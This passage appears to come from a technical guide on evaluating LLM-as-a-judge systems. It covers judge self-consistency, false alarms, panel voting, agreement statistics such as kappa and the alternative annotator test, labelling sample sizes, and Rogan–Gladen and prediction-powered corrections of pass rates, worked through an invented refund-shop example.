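A judge can also contradict itself when given the same prompt again. Norman and colleagues had 16 judges repeat their comparisons three to five times at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose the most likely next word. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' average agreement with themselves was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Older studies found that judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. Some models no longer let users set the temperature.

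Results can also change over time. Scale AI's *smoothing out llm variance* reports that results on the same test differed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day when a supplier upgraded the model behind the judge, and the team had to spend time confirming that its products hadn't changed.

The shop can detect both problems by regrading a fixed set of development replies, several times at first and then once a week. If the verdicts change, the judge has changed. Using a fixed version of the model, if the supplier offers one, prevents some of this drift, and taking the majority verdict from several runs reduces random variation.

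A judge can be highly consistent because it is biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the 16 judges, 0.992, partly because it kept favouring the answer in the same position. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that judges can also reach the same verdict repeatedly but give different reasons for it.

### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

A judge has to understand a proof to recognise a subtle mistake in it. If it can't solve the problem, it may grade the answer on how fluent or confident it sounds.

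JudgeBench tests this with pairs of answers to difficult problems, where the correct choice depends on objective correctness and not on taste. Norman and colleagues used 350 pairs and compared the results with those on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences:

| Judge | Agreement with MT-Bench labels | Agreement with JudgeBench labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 66% |
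| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% |

These judges look almost equally good on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4o and Llama were right on only about two thirds of the pairs, while the best judges by spring 2026 were right on almost all of them. The experiment switched off GPT-5.4's internal reasoning to keep the judges comparable, and GPT-5.4 might have done better with it on. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% with its reasoning also switched off.

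RewardBench 2, a newer test of judges, was harder for GPT-5.4. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) raised the model's accuracy by 3.0 points by adding criteria for each type of task, and by 9.8 points by combining several scores, at five times the cost. Using both methods brought accuracy to 83.6%.

Strong judges don't permanently remove this risk, because developers also use them to grade outputs from equally strong models. An evaluator can estimate the risk by having the judge solve a sample of the problems, then comparing its grading errors on those it solved and those it didn't. In the experiment in Blanco's article, where the ten models passed 160 of 400 wrong answers, whether the judge could solve the problem mattered more than whose answer it was grading.

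A stronger model, a reliable reference answer or a program that tests the answer will reduce these errors. The refund criterion requires little difficult reasoning once code has counted the days since delivery, so these errors should matter less to the shop than leniency about implied promises.

### Google's advice on auditing a judge

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes its three parts:

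1. Measure the judge's internal stability by grading the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the scoring instructions are ambiguous.
2. Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. A lenient judge can otherwise look accurate when most of the test outputs are good.
3. Use several judges. Separate judges can each grade one criterion, and at least two different models can grade the same output so that differences between them become visible.

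The second part is the most important, because a judge that always passes forbidden promises would score perfectly on the first. The third can give early warning between rounds of human labelling.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool from RAND, an American research institute, for teams that don't want to build their own tests.

### False alarms when failures are rare

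Most of the refund judge's flags would be false alarms if only 1% of replies were bad, and a more accurate judge has the same problem when failures are rarer. Suppose 1 in 1,000 outputs is bad, and a judge flags 95% of bad outputs and 2% of good ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 2,093 flags are correct, or about 1 in 22.

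Catching more failures would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. If the judge caught all 100 failures, about 1 flag in 21 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the judge would have to reduce its false alarms to about 95, which means wrongly failing fewer than 1 in 1,000 good outputs.

A lenient judge can also produce mostly false alarms. If it caught only 25 of the 100 bad outputs and still failed 2% of the good ones, 1 flag in 81 would be correct. So a team can't conclude from a review queue full of false alarms that the judge is catching nearly every bad output.

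### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

LLM judges can fail acceptable outputs, sometimes on a large scale. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* reports that MagicSchool's judges failed 140,000 outputs in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and that a second LLM judge did not confirm 94% of these failures. The second judge may have missed some real failures, but analysts clearly couldn't investigate all 140,000.

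The company has 21 judges, which it calls evaluators. Each checks for one type of failure, such as mishandling a pupil's crisis, giving away answers or stopping mid-sentence. They run after the fact and help the team decide what to change in its products, while a separate system sends teachers real-time alerts. The team changed three things.

First, it introduced panels in which one model judges the same output up to five times. The output fails only if every run fails it, and the panel stops as soon as one run passes it. Most outputs pass on the first run, so a panel averages little more than one call. Split verdicts go into a separate, lower-priority record.

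Second, the team chose a model for each evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone and teaching, while GPT-5.4 did best on checks of mathematics and structure. One cheaper evaluator used Claude Haiku 4.5.

Third, the team softened its rubrics, the written instructions for each evaluator. A failure now had to be unambiguous or dominate the whole response, and a single checklist item could no longer fail an output. The old sycophancy rubric failed a response with three phrases of excessive praise close together, so it wrongly failed warm but useful feedback on pupils' work. The new rubric fails a response only if it has at least five such phrases, they visibly displace the educational content, and the problem is obvious before the judge starts counting.

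The team measured the effect on 2,482 invented edge cases with responses by Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were real | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Median share of cases that an evaluator flagged | 1.9% | 0.04% |

The team did not test each change separately, but its records suggest that rubric changes produced most of this large reduction in wasted work. Five evaluators use only one run. One of them, which checks whether the language is too difficult for the pupil's grade, went from flagging 11.28% of cases to none.

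Overall, 48.9% of flags were real failures, but the rate varied widely between evaluators. Two evaluators caught the cut-off or malformed responses, which made up 30 of the 43 real failures. Of the other evaluators' 58 flags, only 13 were real, or 22%. According to the main text, all 20 flags for incomplete answers were false alarms. A table caption lists them as real, but that can't be right because adding them to the 30 cut-off or malformed responses would exceed the total of 43.

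The comparison also probably overstates the improvement somewhat. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the original 4,002 flags, which may have discarded some real failures. The team also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the results, so they may do worse on new cases.

A judge can reduce its false alarms by passing more responses, so the team also tested whether the evaluators still caught severe failures. It wrote 570 examples of such failures, between 12 and 79 per evaluator. Before the changes, 8 of the 21 evaluators missed some of them, but the final versions caught them all. The team rejected one candidate rubric because the evaluator using it passed a response that ignored a pupil's distress and answered only the academic question.

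This test is a useful minimum requirement, but it can't show how many real failures the new evaluators miss. The team kept an example only if people and several LLM judges agreed that it was an obvious failure, which removed the cases the evaluators were most likely to misjudge. Even a perfect score on 12 examples is statistically compatible with a true capture rate as low as 73.5%. Nobody labelled all the cases that the evaluators passed, so moderate and borderline failures could have disappeared from the queue unnoticed.

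*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* acknowledges most of these limits and warns against using unanimous panels to moderate live conversations. The same caution applies to the refund shop if it uses its judge to decide whether to send a reply. Missing a borderline promise would then be worse than reviewing a reply unnecessarily, and a unanimous panel would miss more such promises.

### Why panels gain less than independence suggests

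If a judge wrongly fails 2% of good outputs and its runs are independent, three runs will all fail a given good output only 8 times in a million (0.02³). But at MagicSchool, going from one run to three without changing the rubric cut flags from three of its most critical evaluators by only about 40% on average.

Repeated runs share errors because they use the same model and the same prompt, and only the random choice of words differs between them.

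To see how much this matters, let p be the chance that one run fails a particular good output. A unanimous panel of k runs fails it with probability pᵏ, but p varies from one output to another. The table shows three judges that each wrongly fail 2% of good outputs on a single run, with the expected number of false alarms per 100,000 good outputs:

| How the judge's errors are spread | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs |
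|---|---|---|---|
| Every good output has a 2% chance of failing | 2,000 | 0.8 | Below 0.001 |
| 4% of good outputs have a 50% chance, the rest none | 2,000 | 500 | 125 |
| 2% of good outputs always fail, the rest never | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

MagicSchool's 40% reduction lies between the last two rows. The same arithmetic applies to real failures. A panel of three still catches a blatant failure that every run flags, but only one in eight of those that each run has a 50% chance of flagging.

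Averaging the scores of several judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of k judges are equally large and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average is as precise as that of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are about as precise as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more judges never makes the average more precise than that of two independent ones.

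Using different models as judges can make their errors more independent. Apollo Research found that averaging across models and providers consistently beat running one model several times, and that two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. But verdicts were closely correlated within some model families, especially Anthropic's, so adding a second model from the same family may help little. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

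Correlated verdicts aren't always a bad sign, since two accurate judges will agree by both being right. Correlated errors do limit a panel's accuracy, and measuring that correlation requires human labels. In the audit of video claims, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed on more than 96% of the claims, so a majority vote of the three judges would nearly always have followed those two, whatever GPT-5.2 decided.

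The voting rule also has to suit the kind of errors the judges make. MagicSchool counted an output as failed only if every run failed it, because false alarms were overwhelming its analysts. The minority veto in *Beyond Consensus* needed only 4 of 14 judges to fail an output, because those judges passed too many bad ones. The refund shop could add a second model from another provider and send a reply to a person if either model fails it. This would catch more forbidden promises if the second model fails some of the bad replies that the first one passes, but people would have more replies to review.

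## Testing a judge against human labels

On the refund shop's 200 test replies, the judge passes 144 of the 160 good ones and fails 32 of the 40 bad ones. Suppose the shop also tries a second judge that uses the same prompt with a different model. It passes 152 of the good replies and fails 28 of the bad ones. The baseline is a judge that passes every reply.

| | First judge | Second judge | Passes everything |
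|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human labels | 88% | 90% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Share of "fail" verdicts that are right | 67% | 78% | none given |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0 |

### What each figure hides

The second judge has higher agreement, which counts both kinds of error equally, but it lets through 12 bad promises, compared with 8 for the first. The second judge also has the higher kappa. Kappa would fall if bad replies were rarer, even with the same judge, and so would the share of "fail" verdicts that are right.

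Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the failure rate in this way, but they don't show which replies the judge gets wrong. The second judge made 14 of its 20 errors on the 24 replies that the annotators disagreed on. It matches the human label on 97% of the undisputed replies but only 42% of the disputed ones, compared with 92% and 58% for the first judge. The second judge seems to handle clear cases well but to apply a different standard from the customer service director's on borderline ones. A clearer rule might fix that, but the shop has to work out that rule from its development replies rather than from these.

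### Choosing a judge by Youden's J

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that evaluators should use it to choose between judges. Their reason is that most evaluations compare systems, and J is the fraction of a true difference that survives in the judge's verdicts. If p is the true pass rate, the judge passes

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) = (1 − specificity) + J × p

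of the outputs. A 10-point fall in the true pass rate therefore appears as 7 points with the first judge and 6.5 with the second. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, equals (J + 1)/2 and ranks judges in the same order. Here it is 0.85 for the first judge and 0.825 for the second.

Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, which were used to rank five AI models by how often each model broke a rule. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for the F1 score. The simulation probably exaggerates this advantage, because it drew each judge's error rates at random between 0 and 1. Half of such judges have a negative J, so they tend to rank models backwards, and nobody would consider using them.

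The argument also leaves out noise. The number of outputs needed to detect a small change in the pass rate is proportional to q(1 − q)/J², where q is the share that the judge passes. A judge with few false alarms has a steadier pass rate, which can make up for a lower J. At the refund shop's 80% pass rate, the second judge needs about 6% fewer replies than the first, despite its lower J.

The same calculation reverses the ranking of two judges in one of the paper's examples. In a sample where 20% of outputs are violations, the first judge catches 25% of the violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest, while the second catches 20% and wrongly flags none. The first judge would need about a third more outputs than the second to detect the same small change, but Collot and colleagues prefer it because its J is higher (0.225 versus 0.20).

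J also implicitly weights the two kinds of error. In the refund sample, one missed promise counts as much as four false alarms, because there are four times as many good replies as bad ones. If 1% of replies were bad, one missed promise would count as much as 99 false alarms. The shop can instead choose its own ratio. The first judge makes four fewer misses and eight more false alarms than the second, so it is better if a missed promise costs the shop more than twice as much as a false alarm. That seems likely if the shop has to honour its promises.

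J is therefore good for discarding weak judges, especially ones that pass nearly everything. It isn't enough to decide between judges that are close, and Collot and colleagues recommend also looking at both error rates.

### How judges compare with people in published studies

None of these measures shows whether a person would have done better. Many studies therefore report the agreement between judge and people next to the agreement among people:

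| | Judge and people (kappa) | People with each other (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first check, 90 replies | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Same study, second check, 180 replies | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Alnasser and colleagues, four labels combined | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Same study, what happened to the original claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Meguimtsop and colleagues, all prompts | 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Same study, "covert" prompts only | 0.55 | 0.66 |

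At first sight, the judges do nearly as well as people or better. The details are less reassuring.

Huang and colleagues test whether chatbots encourage emotional dependence. In their second check, six people labelled 20 replies for each of nine kinds of violation. Claude Opus 4.6 matched them on 97.5% of comparisons about invented personal details, where the people matched each other on 95%. It matched them on only 70% of comparisons about flattery, where the people matched each other on 90%. These percentages are rough, with only 20 replies per violation, but the other two judges also did badly on flattery, at 65% each. A reader who saw only the combined kappa of 0.65 wouldn't know that the judge is excellent at one task and unreliable at another.

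Alnasser and colleagues, who study how models respond when users dispute an answer, had two experts and a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, label whether the model maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. Kappa was almost the same between judge and expert as between the two experts, and they suggest that the distinction is hard for both people and judges. But on the replies where both experts chose the same label, the judge agreed with them only 44.9% of the time, which is surprisingly low given that it matched the first expert on 71% of the full sample. A judge can therefore have a kappa similar to that between experts and still fail on cases that people find easy. When they merged the four labels into claim kept or claim dropped, the judge matched the experts' shared label 85% of the time.

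Meguimtsop and colleagues wrote requests for scientific misconduct at four levels of disguise. Their main judge, GPT-5.5, agreed least with people on the second most disguised level, "covert", but very well on the most disguised level (0.91), so disguise alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Covert requests may have been harder to judge because refusals of them were especially likely to include advice on an ethical alternative, and a reply that both refuses and helps is a borderline case.

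The overall kappa of 0.86 is also too high. The judge agreed with the human consensus on 90.8% of replies, which with two labels would give a kappa of at most 0.82. The calculation must have used more than two labels, presumably because harmless requests had their own pair. The judge then got credit for identifying the kind of request, which its instructions had already specified. The average kappa across the five kinds of prompt is 0.76. The figures for people have the same problem, so comparing the judge with people is still fair.

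### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Judges sometimes agree with human labels much more than the annotators agree with each other. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for made-up values in long transcripts of AI agents working together. The experts' kappa was 0.40, while the judge's kappa with their majority vote was 0.71. Annotator agreement is therefore not a strict limit on a judge, although *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, calls agreement between its two annotators "the ceiling" for its judge.

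The explanation is that a majority vote contains less error than one person's label. Suppose half of the outputs are good, each person labels 80% of them correctly, and people's mistakes are independent:

| | Agreement with one person | Agreement with the majority of three people |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 68% | 74% |
| A judge that is right 90% of the time | 74% | 82% |
| A perfect judge | 80% | 90% |

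Two people agree on only 68% of outputs because either of them may be wrong. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than they do agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other, and it agrees with the majority vote more often still. Comparing the judge's 82% with the 68% exaggerates the judge's advantage, because only the 82% measures agreement with a majority vote. It is fairer to compare the 82% with the 74% that another person would get against the same majority.

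A judge can also agree with people's average rating more than people agree with each other and still do much worse than a perfect judge. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026), judges and people rated the technicality and helpfulness of 198 answers from 1 to 5. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.57 for technicality and 0.43 for helpfulness with the average of three people's ratings, while the people's ratings correlated with each other at only 0.34 and 0.15 on average. If r is the correlation between two people and their errors are independent, a perfect judge would have a correlation of √(3r/(1 + 2r)) with the average of three. That gives about 0.78 for technicality and 0.59 for helpfulness, well above both judges' results. The very low agreement on helpfulness also suggests that the raters had no common standard, so exceeding it is weak evidence that a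 judge is good.

The refund shop could easily make this mistake and conclude that its first judge does better than its two annotators, because the judge has a kappa of 0.65 with the reference labels and the annotators have a kappa of 0.61 with each other. On each of the 24 disputed replies, one annotator's original label matches the reference label, so on average an annotator matches the reference on 188 of the 200 replies, or 94%, compared with the judge's 88%. This comparison favours the annotators, because their own labels helped to produce the reference. To avoid both problems, the shop needs to compare the judge's labels and a person's labels with reference labels that neither of them influenced.

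### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, to make this comparison and give a yes-or-no answer on whether a judge can replace human annotators. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same kind of outputs, typically 50 to 100 of them. For pass/fail labels it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each output, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
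2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's figure, because people cost more than a judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the person's reduced figure. If it is, the judge "wins" against that person.
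5. Repeat this for each annotator, and correct for the number of tests, since running several tests makes it more likely that one succeeds by luck. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%.
6. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the refund shop finds a third annotator and all three label 100 replies. With the director left out, the judge is closer to the other two annotators on 6 replies, the director is closer on 10, and they tie on 84. The judge therefore does at least as well as the director on 90% of replies, and the director does at least as well as the judge on 94%. The director's rate is higher by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.04. With the allowance of 0.2 for experts, the judge wins because 0.04 is four standard errors below 0.2. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge doesn't win because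 the difference is only 1.5 standard errors below the allowance.

A pass therefore doesn't mean the judge is as good as a person. In this example, the director was closer to the others more often, but the judge still won. The result depends heavily on the allowance, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to explain the one they choose.

Rare failures cause a more serious problem. Suppose 5 of the 100 replies are bad and all three annotators label every reply correctly. A judge that passes every reply without reading it ties with each annotator on 95 replies and loses on 5, so it falls short by only 0.05. That is significantly less than even the smallest allowance of 0.1, so the judge beats all three annotators. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for unbalanced labels, and anyone testing a judge of rare failures should use it or report specificity separately.

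Careless annotators can also make the test too easy to pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how well the annotators agree and, if they agree poorly, using an allowance below 0.1 and more outputs. When a single expert sets the standard, a variant of the test compares how well the judge and some non-experts match that expert. This would suit a company with a "benevolent dictator" if the non-experts are competent.

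Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the results are dated. At least one model passed with some form of prompt on nine of the datasets, but none passed on MT-Bench, where the annotators were experts. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. With an allowance of 0.2, the best models usually began to pass with fewer than 100 outputs, and in half of the cases with fewer than 50. With an allowance of 0.1, they typically needed 100 to 150 outputs.

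### Judge's Verdict

The alt-test checks whether a judge is much worse than the people it would replace. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) tests whether a judge agrees with people about as much as another person would. In the study, 54 models and three experts compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

Han and colleagues first required a judge's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, which 36 models achieved. A judge that always scores 0.3 too low can still correlate almost perfectly with people, so the second step used kappa. The researchers averaged each judge's kappa with the three experts and compared the result with the experts' average kappa with each other. They called 23 judges "human-like" because they were within one standard deviation of the experts' average, and 4 "super-consistent"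 because they were more than one standard deviation above it.

These categories are less reliable than their names suggest, partly because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts. The four "super-consistent" judges had kappas between 0.804 and 0.813, barely above the experts' average of 0.801 reported by Han and colleagues. One model with a kappa of 0.798 also received a positive score, which should mean it was above the human average, so the calculation must have used a lower average than the stated one. The two-step approach is still useful because it catches judges that rank answers correctly but grade them too harshly or too leniently.

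The alt-test makes more sense for deciding whether to use a judge, because it allows for sampling error and compares the judge with each annotator on the same outputs. Neither method shows whether the judge passes bad outputs or fails good ones, so the refund shop would still need its two-by-two table.

### How many labelled outputs a test needs

The shop has 200 test replies, but its estimate of specificity comes from only the 40 bad ones. The first judge labeled 32 of those correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.90. The second judge labeled 28 correctly, which gives an interval of 0.55 to 0.82. The estimate of sensitivity is more precise, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.94 for the first judge, because it comes from 160 good replies.

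The intervals overlap so much that the shop can't be confident the first judge catches more bad promises. Even if it caught every bad reply that the second judge caught, plus four more, two equally good judges would split four disagreements that unevenly one time in eight by chance. As with prompts, the shop should use its development replies to choose between judges if it has enough of them.

How precisely the shop can measure specificity depends mainly on how many bad replies it labels. To measure a specificity of about 0.8 to within plus or minus 10 points, it needs about 60 bad replies, which means labelling about 300 random ones. To get within 5 points, it needs about 250 bad replies, or 1,250 random ones. If only 1% of replies were bad, it would have to label roughly 6,000 and 25,000 random replies instead. In the simulation by Collot and colleagues, labels beyond about 1,000 to 2,000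 did little to improve the choice of judge.

Sampling by the judge's verdict finds failures faster than random sampling. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* sampled equal numbers of facts that its judge had accepted and rejected, where there were enough. The judge had accepted about 79% of the facts in the summaries as supported by the meeting. An annotator who marked every fact as supported would have agreed with the judge about 79% of the time in a random sample, but only about 50% of the time in an even split.

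However, an evaluator can't calculate sensitivity and specificity directly from the raw counts in such a sample. Suppose the refund shop labels 100 replies that the first judge failed and 100 that it passed, and finds about 67 bad replies in the first group and 5 in the second. The judge actually catches 80% of bad replies, but the raw counts would give 67/72, or 93%, because half the sample is failed replies, while the judge fails only 24% of all replies. The shop has to weight each group by its share of all replies. The bad replies that the judge caught make up 0.24 × 0.67 = 16% of all replies and the ones it missed make up 0.76 × 0.05 = 4%, which gives 16/20 = 80%.

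Even this method works poorly when failures are very rare. If 1% of 10,000 replies are bad, the first judge misses 20 bad replies among the roughly 8,900 it passes. The shop would have to label about 4,500 of those passed replies to find ten of the bad ones. It can search more efficiently by reading the ones that a different judge failed, but it will not find bad replies that both judges miss.

The shop should also break the results down by kind of reply, because an average can hide a weakness such as the one on covert prompts. Small groups give imprecise estimates, though. If 10 of the 40 bad replies concern used goods and the judge catches 5 of them, the interval for its catch rate runs from 0.24 to 0.76. The shop would need to collect more replies about used goods to tell whether the judge is worse at grading them.

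### When annotators share few outputs

The estimate of agreement between people can be even less precise than the estimate for the judge. Large projects often divide the outputs among several people, so any two of them label only a few of the same outputs. In the first check by Huang and colleagues, three pairs of people labelled 30 replies each, with kappas of 0.63, 0.70 and 0.93. With 30 shared replies, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.70 extends nearly 0.3 in each direction, so those three results could easily come from equally careful pairs.

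Combining the pairs gives the human kappa of 0.76, with an interval of very roughly 0.62 to 0.90. The judge's kappa of 0.71 is well inside that interval, so the judge could be as consistent as a person or clearly worse.

It is also best to calculate both kappas on the same outputs. Alnasser and colleagues compared the judge with one expert on 320 replies, but compared the two experts with each other on only 100 of those. Kappa was 0.67 for the judge and the expert and 0.58 for the two experts, but the difference may be partly due to which replies were in the smaller set. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives a fuller picture by reporting the range of kappas across pairs of its five experts. The judge's kappa with the experts' combined label was 0.77 on whether a model had just recalled a law from memory, and kappas between pairs of experts ranged from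 0.62 to 0.88. A team that divides up its labelling can have everyone label one shared set, chosen at random so that it is no easier or harder than the rest.

### When to test again

Measured error rates apply only to the judge, prompt and graded system that were tested. When Huang and colleagues changed only the judge model, Claude Opus 5.5 was found to violate 28.5% of the checks with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 29.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.2% with GPT-5.4. The researchers had revised the instructions until Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted them as intended, so another model may interpret them differently.

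A change in the graded system can also affect how well a judge performs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave violation rates within 3 points of each other for every model that violated fewer than 40% of the checks, but differed by 4 to 11 points on the rest. This is partly because a judge that misses a fixed share of violations underestimates the violation rate by more points when violations are more common. But a new system can also fail in new ways. If the refund assistant starts to offer vouchers, the judge may not classify a forbidden voucher as a promise, even if it did well on the old replies.

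How much labeling a retest needs depends on what has changed. After a change to the judge's model or prompt, the shop can run the new judge on the same 200 replies, because the human labels are still valid. If it does this many times, though, the test set becomes development data. After a change to the assistant, people have to label a fresh sample of its replies. If the refund policy changes, they also have to check the old labels, because a reply that was a forbidden promise under a 30-day limit may be acceptable under a 60-day one.

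## Turning judge verdicts into a pass rate with error bars

The refund shop's 200 test replies date from the autumn. In January, many more customers ask for refunds after the 30 days have passed, because their goods were Christmas presents. The manager wants to know how many of 10,000 January replies avoid a forbidden promise, and nobody has labelled any of them. The shop runs its second judge, which had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 on the test set, and the judge passes 60%. (The January figures are invented too.)

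### Why the judged pass rate is biased

With a true pass rate of p, the share q that the judge passes is on average, as before,

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

In the autumn, when p was 80%, the judge correctly passed 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of replies and wrongly passed another 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, for a raw pass rate of 82%. This was only 2 points too high because the bad replies it passed nearly balanced the good ones it failed.

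This judge's two errors cancel out when the true pass rate is 86%. The raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 86% and too low when it is above. The overestimate is largest for the worst systems, and the judge would still pass 30% of replies if every one were bad.

Judging more replies doesn't remove the bias caused by the judge's errors. With 10,000 replies, the usual 95% interval around 60% is only 1 point either way, so the figure looks precise even though it is badly wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which intervals of this kind almost never contained the true rate, except near the rate at which wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out.

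### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives an estimate of the true pass rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's J, here 0.65. A judged pass rate of 60% therefore means a true pass rate of about (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 46%. If the judge had passed 70% of outputs, the true pass rate would be about 62%.

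The formula can give impossible results, such as a corrected rate of 103% if this judge passed 97% of a batch. A small excess over 100% may be chance, but a large one suggests that the judge's error rates on the new replies differ from those on the test set.

### Error bars for the corrected rate

The correction uses three measured quantities, and each adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

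variance = [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity, n is the number of judged replies, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of test replies that people failed and passed. For the shop, n is 10,000, m₀ is 40 and m₁ is 160:

| Source of uncertainty | Term in the brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 judged replies | 0.000024 | 1% |
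| 40 replies that people failed | 0.001522 | 95% |
| 160 replies that people passed | 0.000063 | 4% |

The terms add up to 0.00161. Dividing by 0.65² gives a variance of 0.0038, so the standard error is 6.2 points and the 95% margin is about 12 points. The true January rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 58%. Judging a million replies would leave the margin at 12 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from measuring specificity on only 40 bad replies.

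For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly different interval. To calculate it, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, make a similar adjustment to the judged rate, and shift its centre a little. For the shop, the interval runs from 31% to 56%.

### Where further labels help most

Labeling 60 more bad replies would cut the shop's margin of error from 12 points to 8, while labeling 60 more good ones would leave it at 12.

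Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing labels between the two groups. The interval is shortest when

m₀ ≈ (1/q − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)] × m₁

The shop gets (1/0.60 − 1) × √(0.30/0.05) = 1.6, so it should have labeled about 1.6 bad replies for every good one. With 124 bad and 76 good replies, the same total of 200 labels would have given a margin of 7.7 points. The rule is an approximation that assumes an accurate judge. The exact optimum for this judge is about 2.5 bad replies for every good one, but that would only reduce the margin to 7.6 points. An evaluator who doesn't yet know the error rates can estimate them from a pilot of about ten replies of each kind.

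The shop can't know which replies people will fail until people have read them, so the safest way to find bad replies is to label random January replies. More than half of them are bad, so about 110 labels should yield 60 bad replies. Using only replies that the judge failed would make the judge's specificity look too high. Customer complaints probably over-represent blatant promises, which are easier for the judge to catch. The shop can also use random January labels more efficiently than the Rogan–Gladen correction does.

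### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the average human label and uses the judge to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose people pass 80% of 200 randomly chosen replies and the judge passes 82% of the same replies, but the judge passes 84% of the 10,000 unlabelled ones. The labelled sample seems to contain slightly more bad replies than usual, so PPI raises the human figure by the 2-point difference:

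estimate = human pass rate + (judged rate on unlabelled replies − judged rate on labelled replies) = 80% + (84% − 82%) = 82%

This method needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. If the judge is consistently lenient, its leniency affects both judged rates and cancels out.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ, which depends on how informative the judge is. A λ of 0 leaves the judge's verdicts out of the estimate, and a λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI. For pass/fail labels, the best λ is roughly the human pass rate among replies the judge passed minus the human pass rate among those it failed. On the autumn test set, people passed 152 of the 164 replies that the judge passed (93%) and 8 of the 36 that it failed (22%). The difference is 0.70, and a small correction for sample size lowers it to 0.69. The estimate is then 80% + 0.69 × 2 = 81.4%.

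### Precision and changes in the mix of outputs

The first two columns of figures below give 95% margins, in percentage points, when the shop has 200 random human labels and 10,000 judged replies from the same period. The last column shows the result of applying the autumn labels to January's replies, assuming that the true January rate is 46% and the judge's error rates have not changed.

| Method | Margin in autumn (80% pass) | Margin in January (46% pass) | January estimate from autumn labels |
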